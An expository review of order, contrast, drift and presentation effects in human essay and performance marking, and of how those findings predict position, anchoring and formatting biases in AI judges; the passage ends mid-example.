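# Order, contrast and presentation effects in human essay marking, and what they predict about AI judges

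## How essays and model outputs are scored, and how order and appearance can distort the score

The main weakness of essay marking is that the mark depends partly on things other than the writing. Two raters (people who score essays) often disagree about the same essay. The same rater may also mark it differently if it follows a very good essay, comes late in a long day, or is in bad handwriting. Researchers have measured the unreliability of essay marks since at least the 1930s. In recent years developers have also used AI judges, which are language models that score a text or choose between texts, and these show similar biases. It is an open question how far the human research could have predicted the AI judges' biases, and the answer depends on what counts as the same bias.

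### How raters score essays

Most large examinations give raters a rubric. ETS, the American testing organisation, uses the term for scoring criteria, a scoring guide or a rating scale with descriptors. Each rater has to apply the rubric "in the same way every time" (ETS, 2010). Raters give the whole essay one mark on a holistic scale, or mark several criteria separately on an analytic scale.

*Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated bibliography by Haswell and Elliot (2019), describes an early comparison of impression and analytic scoring. Around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers score 75 essays by impression on a hundred-point scale, then another 75 of similar quality on an analytic scale. The impression marks spread more widely, and the analytic marks were more lenient. Handwriting was one of the analytic criteria, so a mark lost for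 untidy handwriting was a legitimate deduction. In a test whose rubric doesn't include handwriting, the same deduction would be an error because handwriting would be construct-irrelevant, meaning that it affects the score without being part of what the examiners mean to measure.

In England, a single rater commonly marks each examination essay analytically, according to *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. In double marking, two raters mark each essay independently. Some systems of multiple marking average the marks, however far apart they are. The county of Devon did this from 1940, when four teachers each gave a quick mark on a 13-point scale to some 2,500 essays by children seeking grammar school places. Other systems send an essay to another rater when the first marks differ too much.

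*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) describes a modern case of that kind, a college entrance examination in one Chinese province. Two raters scored each English essay holistically out of 20, and a third stepped in when their scores differed by four points or more, which happened for 17% of essays. The 88 raters produced about 147,000 scores in five days, an average of more than 330 essays per rater per day, so raters scored each essay shortly before or after many others.

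Double marking is expensive and may improve grading only slightly. *Review of double marking research*, published by the British government, found strong evidence from the 1940s to the 1980s that double marking is more reliable than single marking, but the smaller number of studies from the two decades before the review suggest only a slight gain. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, estimated that marking every English paper twice would move about one pupil in 100 to the correct grade, or about four in 100 if a third marker dealt with the large disagreements.

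In comparative judgement, raters see two essays and say which is better, instead of scoring each one on a scale. Many raters do this for many pairs, and a statistical model uses their choices to place the essays on a scale. Research Matters' *Editorial* (2022) notes that commercial services use the method widely in England for schoolchildren's writing. It also cites work by Benton and Gallacher that attributes the method's accuracy to the many judgements and the model rather than to the act of comparing. Ofqual found comparative judgement as reliable as traditional marking and much quicker than double marking, according to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*.

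### How AI judges score texts

Human and machine scoring have begun to merge. No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a product for schools, uses AI comparative judgement as one of its two markers.

AI judges mostly work in formats that human raters would recognise. The model scores a single text in pointwise judging and picks the better of two in pairwise judging. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a third common format, listwise judging, in which the model ranks several texts placed in one prompt (the input to a single model call).

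The formats overlap. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a rubric with a description for each score is in effect a multiple-choice question, so even a judge that sees a single text can favour a score because of its place in the list. They also found that the order of the criteria shifted the scores when a prompt covered several criteria at once. Position bias, then, is an AI judge's preference for an answer, a score option or a criterion because of its place in the prompt.

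An AI judge can also score several items in one conversation, with the earlier texts and scores still in the prompt when it scores the next text. Sometimes the earlier material is included deliberately. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests prompts that put one scored example before the text to be scored, with the aim of making the judge's scale more consistent. According to the paper, a judge may rate the same response differently depending on what other examples it has seen. In other systems, the earlier material simply remains from a previous step, for instance when a model revises its answer several times and the last score stays in the prompt with each new version.

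### Four distortions

A sequential effect is any influence of earlier items, or of place in the reading order, on the current score. A contrast effect pushes the score away from the quality of earlier items. For example, an essay worth 12 out of 20 gets 11 because the three before it were excellent. An assimilation effect pulls the score towards the quality of earlier items, so the same essay after the same three gets 13. Early experiments mostly found contrast, while *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found assimilation in the Chinese data. Both effects can occur in one group of raters, in which case the average effect may be close to zero even though individual essays gain or lose marks.

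Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standard over a session, regardless of the neighbouring essays. The 12-mark essay might get 12 at nine in the morning and 11 at five in the afternoon. Fatigue is the most obvious possible cause, and Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, list it, along with sequencing and timing, as a possible influence on scores. Practice could also make a rater stricter or more lenient.

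A presentation effect is a change in score caused by how a text looks when its words stay the same. For example, an essay might get 12 in neat handwriting and 11 in a scrawl. The nearest counterpart in AI judges is formatting bias, a preference for headings, bold type, lists or other formatting when the content is the same.

### Two formulas

For pointwise judging, a simple sum holds all four distortions:

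score = quality + a × appearance + b × quality of earlier items + c × place in the session + noise

Appearance can be a neatness rating, or just 1 for a neat copy and 0 for a messy one. The quality of earlier items counts from the average, so that a run of average essays adds nothing. A negative b is contrast and a positive b is assimilation. Suppose b is −0.1 on a 20-point scale and the preceding essays were five points better than average: the present essay loses half a mark. The drift coefficient c can look harmless and still matter, since a loss of 0.003 marks per essay comes to a whole mark after 330 essays, about one day's work in the Chinese examination. (These coefficients are invented for illustration.)

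The sum also shows which errors double marking can reduce. Averaging two raters' scores reduces the noise. It also reduces the b term if the raters read the essay among different essays, as they would have in China, where the organisers distributed scanned essays at random. It does not reduce the a term if both raters dislike the same handwriting.

The formula omits rater severity. Some raters mark everything low and others mark everything high, regardless of order or appearance. A lenient rater produces long runs of high scores, which look like assimilation when an analyst pools all the raters and correlates neighbouring marks. Statisticians handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the rater together. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) applies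 that model to AI judges' scores.

Pairwise judging needs a formula for a choice, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out, each text has a positive strength, and the probability that one text beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A text of strength 3 beats a text of strength 1 three times in four. In logarithms this becomes a subtraction. The log-odds of a win (the natural logarithm of the chance of winning over the chance of losing) equal the difference between the texts' log-strengths, which one can read as their difference in quality. Comparative judgement usually runs on the same model. Adding order and appearance gives:

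log-odds that the first text wins = quality difference + position term + a × appearance difference

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form without the appearance part and traces it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. The position term favours the first text when positive and the second when negative.

If two texts are equal in quality and appearance and the position term is 0.4, the log-odds that the first text wins are 0.4. The odds are then about 1.49 to 1, and the first text wins about 60% of the time. If the texts swap places, the other one wins 60% of the time. The two texts' probabilities of winning from first place therefore add up to 1.2. An unbiased judge's would add up to 1, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) treats any departure from 1 as a sign of position bias. The same position term has less effect when the texts differ more in quality. If the better text leads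 by 2 on the log-odds scale, it wins about 92% of the time from first place and 83% from second. The gap is roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 20 for the equal pair, so position bias mostly affects the outcome when the texts are close in quality.

An analyst can separate the position term from quality only if the order varies enough. If one text always came first, nobody could tell whether it won because of its quality or its position. Katoch and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that AI judges have compared, because one chatbot's answers appeared second far more often than first. They estimate a position term of −0.165, which would give the first of two equal answers about 46% of the wins. They call the bias confirmed, but their printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign,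 since an interval centred on the estimate would end near −0.077. The estimate is weak evidence until someone checks this.

### Memory

The formulas apply to both people and models, but human raters cannot erase their memory of earlier essays, and this difference affects every comparison of sequential effects. An experimenter can choose which essays a rater reads first in a session, but the rater will already have read many others before it begins.

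An AI judge has no such history when it scores each essay in a fresh context, a new model call with no earlier items or scores, so the b and c terms do not apply. As long as the model stays the same, it treats the three-hundredth essay as it treats the first, apart from random variation in its output. An AI judge can therefore show a sequential effect only if its prompt contains earlier material.

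This allows a cleaner experiment than any with raters. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave models the same answers to score with and without a few lines of text about an earlier attempt and its score. Any systematic difference between the two conditions has to come from those lines. (It need not come from the score alone, since the lines also told the model that the answer was a revision.)

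A fresh context does not reduce position bias, because the competing texts or options are in the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of judging lists and found the bias strongest when the model judged a whole list directly.

### Five tests of a precedent

A human finding is a good precedent for a machine bias if someone who knew only the human study could have guessed the machine result. This test consists of five questions.

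1. Does the bias appear in AI judges at all? A null result counts only if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the human size.

2. Does it run in the same direction? There are only two directions, so a guess is right half the time and a match proves little by itself. AI judges may not even share a direction: across the 21 that Cai and colleagues tested, the position effect varied in sign as well as in size.

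3. Is it of similar size? Marks out of 20 and scores out of 5 need a common unit, usually the shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Direction can match while size does not. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study of moral decisions in which a change of wording shifted language models' responses by 45% and people's by 5%.

4. Does it arise under the same conditions? Some human conditions have no machine counterpart. Professional raters show less assimilation when more time passes between one essay and the next, according to a study by Attali that *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes, and a pause between model calls changes nothing in the prompt.

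5. Does the same remedy work? Here a shared failure is also a match. Anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate, persists in people who know about it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that telling the model to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the shift either, though they tried the warning on only one combination of model and numerical scoring task.

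## Experiments that change the essays read before

Existing marks cannot show whether a rater was unfair to an essay that came after three excellent ones, because an essay that got 11 out of 20 may have deserved 11. Essays rarely have an objectively correct mark, and Meadows and Billington, who reviewed the research on marking reliability, call this a major difficulty in measuring bias. Experimenters get around it by comparing the marks that the same essay receives when raters read different essays before it.

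### The planted essay

The experimenter puts the same essay of middling quality in two piles, after several good essays in one and after several poor essays in the other. A different group of raters marks each pile, and the experimenter compares the essay's average score in the two groups. If the raters are assigned to piles at random, a reliable difference must come from the essays they read before it.

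In 1975, Hales and Tokar had student teachers mark two average essays after a block of either five good essays or five poor ones. The student teachers gave significantly lower marks after the good block, a contrast effect. In 1980, Hughes, Keeling and Tuck also found a contrast effect, which was larger for average essays than for good or poor ones. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, since an essay that deserves 19 out of 20 can gain at most one mark from following weak essays. Paden (1986), in *The Potential Dual Effect of Context Effects and Score Level Effects*, proposed an index of how much an essay's score changes on a second reading, which takes account of both the surrounding essays and its first score. The proposal was theoretical, but it fits the finding that the same surrounding essays don't affect every essay's mark equally.

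Comparing ratings given after good essays with ratings given after poor ones doesn't show which set changed the ratings. Suppose the planted essay averages 11 after good essays and 13 after poor ones. The good essays may have lowered its score, the poor ones may have raised it, or both. Daly and Dickson-Markman raised this objection to the earlier experiments in 1982 and added two control groups. One group rated the planted essay by itself, and the other rated it after a block of mixed quality, which controlled for any effect of reading several essays first, regardless of their quality. Ratings of the planted essay still depended on the quality of the essays before it.

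Spear's experiments, published in 1996 and 1997, were closer to ordinary school marking because practising teachers marked genuine science reports. She expected teachers to mark such reports more objectively than essays, which should have made contrast effects less likely, but she found them anyway. Two reports of contrasting quality shifted the mark of the next one more than a single report did. *Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, summarises the 1997 study as finding that teachers marked poorer work more harshly after good work, and better work more favourably after poor work. Marking a strong and a weak pupil's reports one after the other therefore widens the gap between their marks.

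A 1991 study by Vaughan gives some evidence of how this happens. Raters spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they scored essays holistically. They often said that an essay was better or worse than the previous one, and the essays tended to merge into one long text in their minds. The study shows that raters who are supposed to compare each essay with a scale also compare it with its neighbours, though it doesn't prove that these comparisons changed any marks.

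Meadows and Billington report the direction of these effects but not their size. Two other experiments report sizes, but neither used essays, and their results differ in direction.

### Handwriting samples and the opposite result

MacPherson (1960), in a master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, tested the textbook belief that an average piece of work suffers when it follows a good one. He asked people to grade handwriting samples instead of essays, because one essay rater might attend mainly to grammar and another to style, and averaging their scores could hide a strong effect in each. The raters were supposed to score the handwriting itself, so the study did not test presentation effects.

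First, twelve people graded 215 samples on a standard handwriting scale. MacPherson discarded the grades of two who agreed poorly with the average. He then picked samples that the other ten had graded fairly consistently as good, average or poor.

Ten education students then scored a series of 168 handwriting samples on a scale from 1 to 25. They saw the samples on a filmstrip, for at most ten seconds each, and could not look back. Some average samples followed a single good or poor sample, and others followed four in a row. A week later the students scored the series again with the average samples swapped, so that each one followed good handwriting once and poor handwriting once. MacPherson could therefore compare each student's two scores for the same sample.

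The students gave average samples a mean of 12.7 after one good sample and 11.8 after one poor sample. The means were 13.5 after four good samples and 12.1 after four poor ones. Both differences were significant at the 1% level, and both were in the opposite direction to the textbook belief. MacPherson used "contrast effect" for an influence in either direction, so in his summary he calls this a contrast effect, though the usual name is assimilation.

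He also concluded that only the last sample mattered, because the 1.4-point difference after four samples was not significantly larger than the 0.9-point difference after one. Ten students are too few to support that conclusion. If we treat the two estimates (standard errors 0.26 and 0.31) as independent, the extra effect of the longer run is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 0.4, so the three additional samples may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect.

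These students assimilated, whereas the student teachers in 1975 showed contrast. Psychologists had mostly found contrast in judgements of weight, pitch and loudness, and MacPherson left open what decides the direction. His procedure differed from the later essay experiments in several ways, since the students worked fast through a long series in which good and poor samples kept alternating. Someone who has ten seconds and has just written 19 may simply write another number near 19. The experiment can't separate the effect of the last score from the effect of the last sample's quality. Fast work through a long series is also closer to an examiner's day than marking a short pile of essays is, and professional raters have also shown assimilation.

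A second experiment tested whether a sample's place in the series affected its mark. Ten more students took part, but MacPherson dropped two who did not distinguish good, average and poor samples clearly enough. The other eight became slightly more generous, giving the same mixture of samples an average of 12.9 near the beginning and 13.3 near the end. But three average-quality samples got 13.1 at the very end of the series and 13.9 when they came earlier. That drop was significant only at the 5% level and was based on few samples. If the drop is real, a single drift coefficient can't describe a session, because it can't represent a rise followed by a drop.

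### Clinicians watching doctors

*Relatively speaking* (Yeates, Cardell and colleagues, 2015) applied the planted-essay design to medical training. Sixty-one clinicians, randomly divided into three groups, watched the same videos of first-year doctors performing well, poorly or at a borderline level. Each group saw the videos in a different order, and the clinicians gave a score and written feedback after each one.

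Clinicians gave a good performance an average score of 5.01 after a poor one and 4.36 without that influence. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one and 3.55 without that influence. Both differences show contrast. The shifts were similar in points, 0.65 for the good performance and 0.59 for the borderline one. In standard deviations (d), they were 1.3 and 0.7, because the clinicians' scores for the good performance varied less.

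A single earlier performance was therefore enough to cause contrast. Across the whole series of scores, the size of the effect seemed to depend on an average of recent performances, not just the last one. If so, one excellent doctor after two ordinary ones would move the next score less than three excellent doctors in a row. This agrees with Spear's finding that two reports had more effect than one, and conflicts with MacPherson's view that only the last item counts.

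The clinicians' written comments became more positive or negative along with their scores, although the points they covered did not change. If the clinicians had seen each performance accurately and merely stretched the number scale, giving a 5 because they had just given a 2, their comments should have stayed the same. Yeates and colleagues took the change in the comments to mean that contrast does not come only from difficulty in turning an impression into a number.

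### From the experiment to the examination

Taken together, these experiments show that earlier work can change a later mark. How much it matters in an examination is harder to say.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* points out that most of these essay experiments used inexperienced, untrained raters who gave only a few scores each. Spear's teachers and the clinicians are exceptions, so contrast effects are not limited to beginners. The small number of scores is a separate problem, because a short experiment covers only the period when raters are still settling into the task, while examiners do most of their marking well after that.

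The sequences in these experiments are also extreme. Suppose an essay loses a tenth of a mark for each mark by which the recent essays are above average, and gains a tenth for each mark below. If an experiment's good and poor blocks are ten marks apart, the planted essay will score one mark lower after the good block than after the poor one. If a real pile is in random order and its marks have a standard deviation of three, the average of five consecutive essays will typically differ from the overall average by only about 1.3 marks, so the next essay will gain or lose about 0.13 marks. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two effects depends only on how far apart the earlier essays' marks are. Long runs are also rare in random order. If one essay in five counts as good, a rater who marks 330 essays a day would meet five good ones in a row about once in twelve days.

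Examiners do not always mark essays in random order. When Meadows and Billington wrote, the English exam board AQA told examiners to mark one school or college at a time and, as far as possible, to follow the order of the candidate numbers, which each school assigned itself. A selective school would give the examiner a long run of good essays, and a school that numbered its candidates by ability group would create blocks close to those in the experiments. An effect that averages out over a random pile could then repeatedly affect the same kind of candidate, such as an ordinary pupil in a strong school.

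Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, tested whether the laboratory result held in real assessments. An OSCE is a clinical examination in which candidates complete a circuit of short tasks. They used scores from a 2011 British clinical assessment and from a circuit of short interviews at the University of Alberta in 2008. Candidates tended to score lower after a higher-scoring candidate, and the relationship was stronger with the average of the previous three scores. On some occasions it explained as much as 11% of the variation in scores (a correlation of about −0.33). The relationship was weaker than in the laboratory. The researchers had expected this because neighbouring candidates in a real examination differ less than videos chosen to be good or poor.

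These records are weaker evidence of cause than the videos, which were part of an experiment, but they are good evidence that contrast also happens outside the laboratory. They can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in essay marking, where examiners read instead of watching and the professional records point towards assimilation.

### Remedies inside the experiments

Hughes and Keeling, at first with Tuck, spent several years trying to remove the effect they had found. They began with analytic scoring, but analytic and holistic raters were equally susceptible. They had expected that raters who gave separate weight to style, originality and grammar would rely less on a general impression, and so be less influenced by the previous essay. Perhaps raters also make comparisons when they give each separate mark, so one who has just read five very original essays may find the next one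 unoriginal.

The same experiment tested whether practice at grading changed the effect. Some raters met the block of good or poor essays early, and others met it only after grading several essays of varied quality. The late block had as much effect as the early one. This is hard to reconcile with another result that Meadows and Billington report from the 1980 work, that contrast tended to disappear after raters had marked a number of essays. Hughes and colleagues thought the raters' standards had become established by then.

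Both results could hold if a block's influence fades as a rater reads on, while a new block later in the pile has as strong an effect as the first. A rater who compared each essay with an average of recent ones would show this pattern. Later evidence also suggests that practice doesn't make raters immune. Spear concluded that reading several pieces of work before starting to mark, as many teachers do, is probably not enough to protect the first few marks. In the British and Canadian assessments, the effect persisted after examiners had judged several candidates. Meadows and Billington still suggest reading a good range of essays in advance, because contrast seems to be greatest at the start. Doing so takes little effort, but these findings give no reason to rely on it.

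In 1983 Hughes and colleagues tested whether warning raters about the influence of earlier essays would reduce it. They gave one group no warning and warned a second. They also warned a third group, and asked its members to sort the essays into broad categories of quality, then reread them before giving final grades. The earlier essays influenced all three groups to about the same extent. The third group's result is more surprising, because sorting and rereading gave those raters a chance to compare all the essays and correct any mark that depended on where an essay first appeared.

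In their last attempt, in 1984, Hughes and Keeling gave raters model essays to consult during marking. Haswell and Elliot describe how schools in the early twentieth century used sample matching, in which a rater scored an essay by finding its place in a set arranged from best to worst. Later American examinations combined model essays with scoring guides and thorough training. The effect persisted in Hughes and Keeling's experiment, even though model essays should have kept the standard steady by staying the same whatever the rater had just read. They concluded that it may be "an unavoidable concomitant of essay scoring" where written expression is the main thing assessed. Meadows and Billington leave open whether models would help more in subjects where raters mainly check facts.

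Although model essays failed to prevent contrast effects within one rater's pile here, they may still bring a severe rater's marks closer to a lenient one's. But an examination board can't assume that a rater with model essays at hand has stopped comparing neighbouring essays. Developers of AI judges make a similar assumption when they put scored examples in a prompt to keep the scale steady.

All these remedies try to change how the rater reads, but an exam board can also change the order of the essays. In a random order, the essays read before still help or hurt individual essays, but they don't systematically favor or penalize a school or an ability group, and a second rater reading in a different order would reduce the remaining effect. None of these experiments tested that.

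### Order inside one essay

Order also matters within a single essay, where raters seem to score the whole in line with its early part. For a 2004 doctoral thesis, *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, Gardiner planted altered essays in a real scoring session of a writing test for Georgia's public universities. Some had many errors in the first half and few in the second, and others had the reverse. Raters rarely revised the impression they formed from the first half, even when the writing changed. In a second study, Gardiner put clumsy or sophisticated passages at chosen points in essays and collected ratings by computer as raters read. The ratings were generally higher when the faults came late. A weak opening thus lowers the score of its own essay, whereas in the contrast experiments a weak essay raises the score of the next one. Raters may treat an opening as evidence about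 the writer and a previous essay as a standard of comparison. When raters judged portfolios, which contain several pieces by one student, they held back their first impressions and averaged the quality of the pieces fairly accurately, although Gardiner's portfolios were more uniform than those teachers usually assess.

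## Records of real marking sessions

Exam boards keep examiners' scores, and researchers can search these records for sequential effects. They can't put the same essay in two piles, so they rely on the order in which essays reach each rater. If that order is random, essay quality can't explain a correlation between neighbouring scores. If a rater's scores still tend to be higher after high scores (which suggests assimilation) or lower after them (which suggests contrast), the cause must lie in the rater or the session.

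A plain correlation between neighbouring scores does not separate a rater's severity from assimilation. It also treats scores for the same essay as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Researchers therefore use a model in which each score depends on the essay, the rater and the rater's earlier scores.

### Raters who follow their own scores

On a large standardised test, professional raters assimilated less to their previous scores after longer gaps. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2011), Attali compared each score with the nine that the same rater had given just before.

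The Chinese examination data cover 67,500 essays and show the size of the effect. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of the rater's previous nine scores that were high (16 or more out of 20). They chose high scores because raters would probably remember them best, since one or two marks at the top of the scale could decide whether a student got into university. The model also included the student's marks on other parts of the English test.

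Differences between essays accounted for 51.9% of the variation in scores, and stable differences between raters for only 1.6%. The rest, nearly half, was inconsistency that neither the essay nor the rater's usual severity explained. Earlier scores explained part of it. After nine high scores, a rater gave the next essay 1.79 more marks than after no high scores (95% credible interval 1.72 to 1.86), or 40% of a standard deviation.

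Only 0.2% of essays came after nine high scores in a row. In a more typical comparison, between essays that came after four high scores and those that came after one, the difference was 0.59 marks, or 13% of a standard deviation. An error of this size would usually go unnoticed, because it is far below the four-mark difference that brought in a third rater.

The effect varied a lot from rater to rater. For seven of the 88 raters, the data were consistent with no effect, while for the most susceptible rater nine high scores added 4.5 marks. Experienced raters were slightly less susceptible, with the effect of nine high scores falling by about 0.12 marks for each large examination they had previously worked on. Lenient raters were also less susceptible than severe ones.

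Agreement with other raters made the largest difference to the effect. The share of a rater's essays that went to a third rater ranged from 11% to 26%, and in the model the effect is 2.4 marks higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. The researchers conclude that better raters assimilate less. But assimilation could instead be causing the disagreement, because a rater whose scores follow the previous ones will disagree with colleagues who read the same essay after different essays.

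### Could it be the rater's mood?

Changes in a rater's leniency during the session could produce the same numbers. Suppose a rater is one mark too generous in the morning and one mark too severe in the afternoon. High scores then bunch in the morning, so a score that follows many high scores is probably a morning score and tends to be high, even though no essay has influenced another. The Chinese model can't rule this out because it assumes that each rater's leniency stayed the same for all five days.

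By a rough calculation, swings in each rater's leniency would need a standard deviation of about three-quarters of a mark to produce the whole 1.79-mark effect. This assumes that about a fifth of all scores were high and that the scores followed a bell curve. Average leniency varies less than that between raters, with a standard deviation of about 0.56 marks, so each rater would have to vary more over time than raters differ from one another. This seems unlikely, but swings half as large would still account for about a quarter of the effect. The swings also wouldn't need to last long, since nine essays take about 13 minutes at a rate of 330 essays in an eight-hour day.

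The researchers report that neighbouring errors in their simplest model looked independent, but they give no figures. Swings in leniency would make neighbouring errors similar, so the result counts against that explanation. It counts equally against the researchers' own explanation, assimilation, which would also make neighbouring errors similar in a model that leaves out the earlier scores.

Each rater may also not have seen the essays in random order, because distributing them randomly among the raters doesn't guarantee that each pile was shuffled. If the essays were released school by school, all the raters would have met a strong school's essays at about the same time. The runs of nine high scores preceded about one score in 500, which gives some reason for concern. Even if a third of all scores were high, unrelated scores would produce such a run only about once in 20,000. Assimilation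 would make long runs more common, but so would spells of leniency or good essays arriving together. The students' other English marks are only a partial safeguard, because they don't fully measure an essay's quality.

Attali found a weaker link between consecutive scores after longer gaps, which fits assimilation to a remembered score better than slow swings in leniency. The memory of a score may fade within minutes, whereas a mood that lasts all morning should affect the next essay about equally after one minute or five. Moods that change within minutes could still produce the same pattern. The gaps also weren't assigned at random, and a long gap may simply mean that the rater was reading more carefully.

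A better test would use another rater's opinion of the previous essay, which the Chinese records contain. If the other rater's score for the previous essay predicted the present score, the present rater's mood couldn't be the reason. The researchers don't report this test. (Experiments on AI judges can avoid the problem by putting a chosen earlier score into the conversation.)

### Late places and late surnames

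Markers can also become steadily more or less lenient as they work through a pile. Pei, Wang and Li looked for such a drift at the University of Michigan in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*. Canvas is an online system where students submit work and staff grade it. By default, it lists the work alphabetically by surname. The records cover assignments in all subjects from 2014 to 2022 and include over 30 million human grades. The main analysis of order uses about 4.4 million of these, after exclusions such as pass/fail work and very long queues.

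Marks fell steadily along the queue. Work in places 11 to 20 scored 0.05 standard deviations lower than work in the first ten places, and work in places 51 to 60 scored 0.21 lower. Comments on work in places 51 to 60 were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 less polite, as measured by language software, after the researchers allowed for the marks.

Work graded last may get lower marks because weaker students hand in their work late or because graders leave the worst work until last. When the researchers removed the last tenth of submissions, the drop in marks for work graded last shrank only to 0.18 standard deviations. They couldn't fully control for graders choosing what to read first.

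Students whose work came late in the queue also asked for a regrade more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the grading had become less accurate. This evidence is weak, because the researchers date each grade by its latest change. If a student asks for a regrade and the grader changes the mark, the work moves towards the end of the queue in the data. Some work may therefore appear late because the student asked for a regrade.

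The surname comparisons are more convincing. Surnames correlate with ethnicity and family background, so a simple difference in marks between early and late surnames would be weak evidence of an order effect. Pei and colleagues first looked at assignments that staff had graded in an order almost unrelated to the alphabet, and found that students graded later still got lower marks. Compared with this near-random order, alphabetical grading raised the marks of students with surnames from A to E by 0.016 standard deviations and lowered those of students from U to Z by 0.017. When graders worked from Z to A, the late surnames gained and the early ones lost, a reversal that family background can't explain.

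The text of the paper gives shifts of about 0.15 standard deviations for surnames, ten times the figures in its regression table. The table's figures are more plausible. University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024) reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between early and late surnames, with early surnames gaining 0.3 and late ones losing 0.3. This agrees with the table if marks have a standard deviation of about 18 points. The figure in the text would require a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is far too small for most university assignments.

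The surname gap is much smaller than the drift because surnames only partly determine a student's place in the marking order. In a small class, even a student named Young is marked early, and a quarter of the work by U–Z students was in the first ten places. Combining the drift with each surname group's usual places gives an expected gap of about 0.04 standard deviations, close to the 0.03 in the table.

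In April 2024 the University of Michigan School of Information said the study was under review at the journal *Management Science*, and The Hechinger Report said it was being revised there. These are therefore working-paper results from one university. Some smaller studies that the paper cites found no link between order and marks.

A steady decline in scores also makes neighbouring scores similar, since early scores are all slightly high and late ones all slightly low. If a model doesn't account for the decline, this similarity could look like assimilation. On the same rough assumptions as before, a decline as large as the one on Canvas would produce only about a fifth of the Chinese effect.

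### Why the direction differs

Records of real examinations don't always show assimilation. In 2008 Ramineni found contrast in ratings from the United States medical licensing examination, using a method and predictors much like the Chinese ones. So the type of data and analysis can't fully explain why experiments and essay records give different results.

Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, also found a contrast effect. They analysed 29,466 interviews for a German study grant, in which each interviewer saw twelve candidates over two days. The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random. A yes vote for one candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points, against an average of 37%. In 8,423 interviews at a consulting company, where interviewers usually saw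 three candidates in a day, the drop was about 13 points, against an average of 31%.

They also ran the test missing from the Chinese study, measuring the previous candidate's quality by two other evaluators' scores. A better previous candidate still lowered the next one's score. In the grant interviews, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's score about a quarter as much as an equal decline in that candidate's own quality. The interviewer's mood can't explain this, because changes in mood would make neighbouring votes more alike and so hide contrast. A negative link between neighbouring marks is therefore stronger evidence of a sequential effect than a positive link of the same size.

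In the grant interviews, the previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate. If interviewers had been aiming for a certain number of yes votes, as they might have done even though neither organisation set a quota, all the other candidates would have mattered about equally.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* offers similarity as one explanation for assimilation. The Chinese students all wrote about the same series of pictures, and earlier psychological research suggests that assimilation occurs when two things seem alike. The interview data appear to contradict this, because contrast was stronger between successive candidates who had more in common, such as gender and field of study.

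However, similarity of background and similarity of quality may have different effects. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's model, an interviewer compares each candidate with earlier ones they remember. They most easily remember recent candidates and those with a similar background, but the comparison changes the score more when the difference in quality is large. Radbruch and Schiprowski note that assimilation is possible when the difference is small, but they think it unlikely when interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart.

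This would fit the planted-essay experiments, which used extreme sequences. In an ordinary pile, a rater may not notice that one essay deserves 11 and the next 12. But contrast also appeared without extreme sequences, among grant candidates who had all finished in the top 2.5% of their school year and came in near-random order.

Speed explains more of the evidence. A rater in a hurry may stay close to the last few scores, whereas one with more time can make a deliberate comparison. The Chinese raters had less than two minutes per essay, and MacPherson's students, who also assimilated, had at most ten seconds per handwriting sample. Grant interviewers saw six candidates a day and read their files the evening before. Attali suggested that professional raters judge partly automatically. Assimilation was also weaker after longer gaps, which fits this explanation.

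None of these studies varied the speed while keeping the items the same, so the explanation is still a guess. The best test would be to give raters the same random pile under a tight and a generous time limit. Experienced essay raters assimilated less, while experienced interviewers showed as much contrast as new ones, which is another hint that assimilation and contrast have different causes.

### Scores as ranks among the items so far

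Contrast doesn't have to come from carelessness. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, consider a judge who has to score each item before seeing the rest. The judge can't know how good the later items will be, so the score reflects the item's rank among those seen so far. If the present item is the t-th in the sequence and ranks r-th from the bottom at that point, then on a scale from 0 to 1:

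score = r / (t + 1) + noise

Apart from noise, the first item always scores 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. As the sequence gets longer, the scores come closer to the items' true percentiles. Wang and Pananjady prove that this rule gives the smallest expected squared error for a judge estimating each item's final rank who considers every order equally likely.

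They tested the idea by asking online workers to rate the size of each circle relative to the whole set. One group saw five small circles and then five large ones. Another saw the five large circles twice. The first group gave the last five circles an average of 8.99 out of 10, and the second gave the same circles 6.78.

The rule can also put two items in the wrong order. Suppose a rater reads five essays and scores them without any noise:

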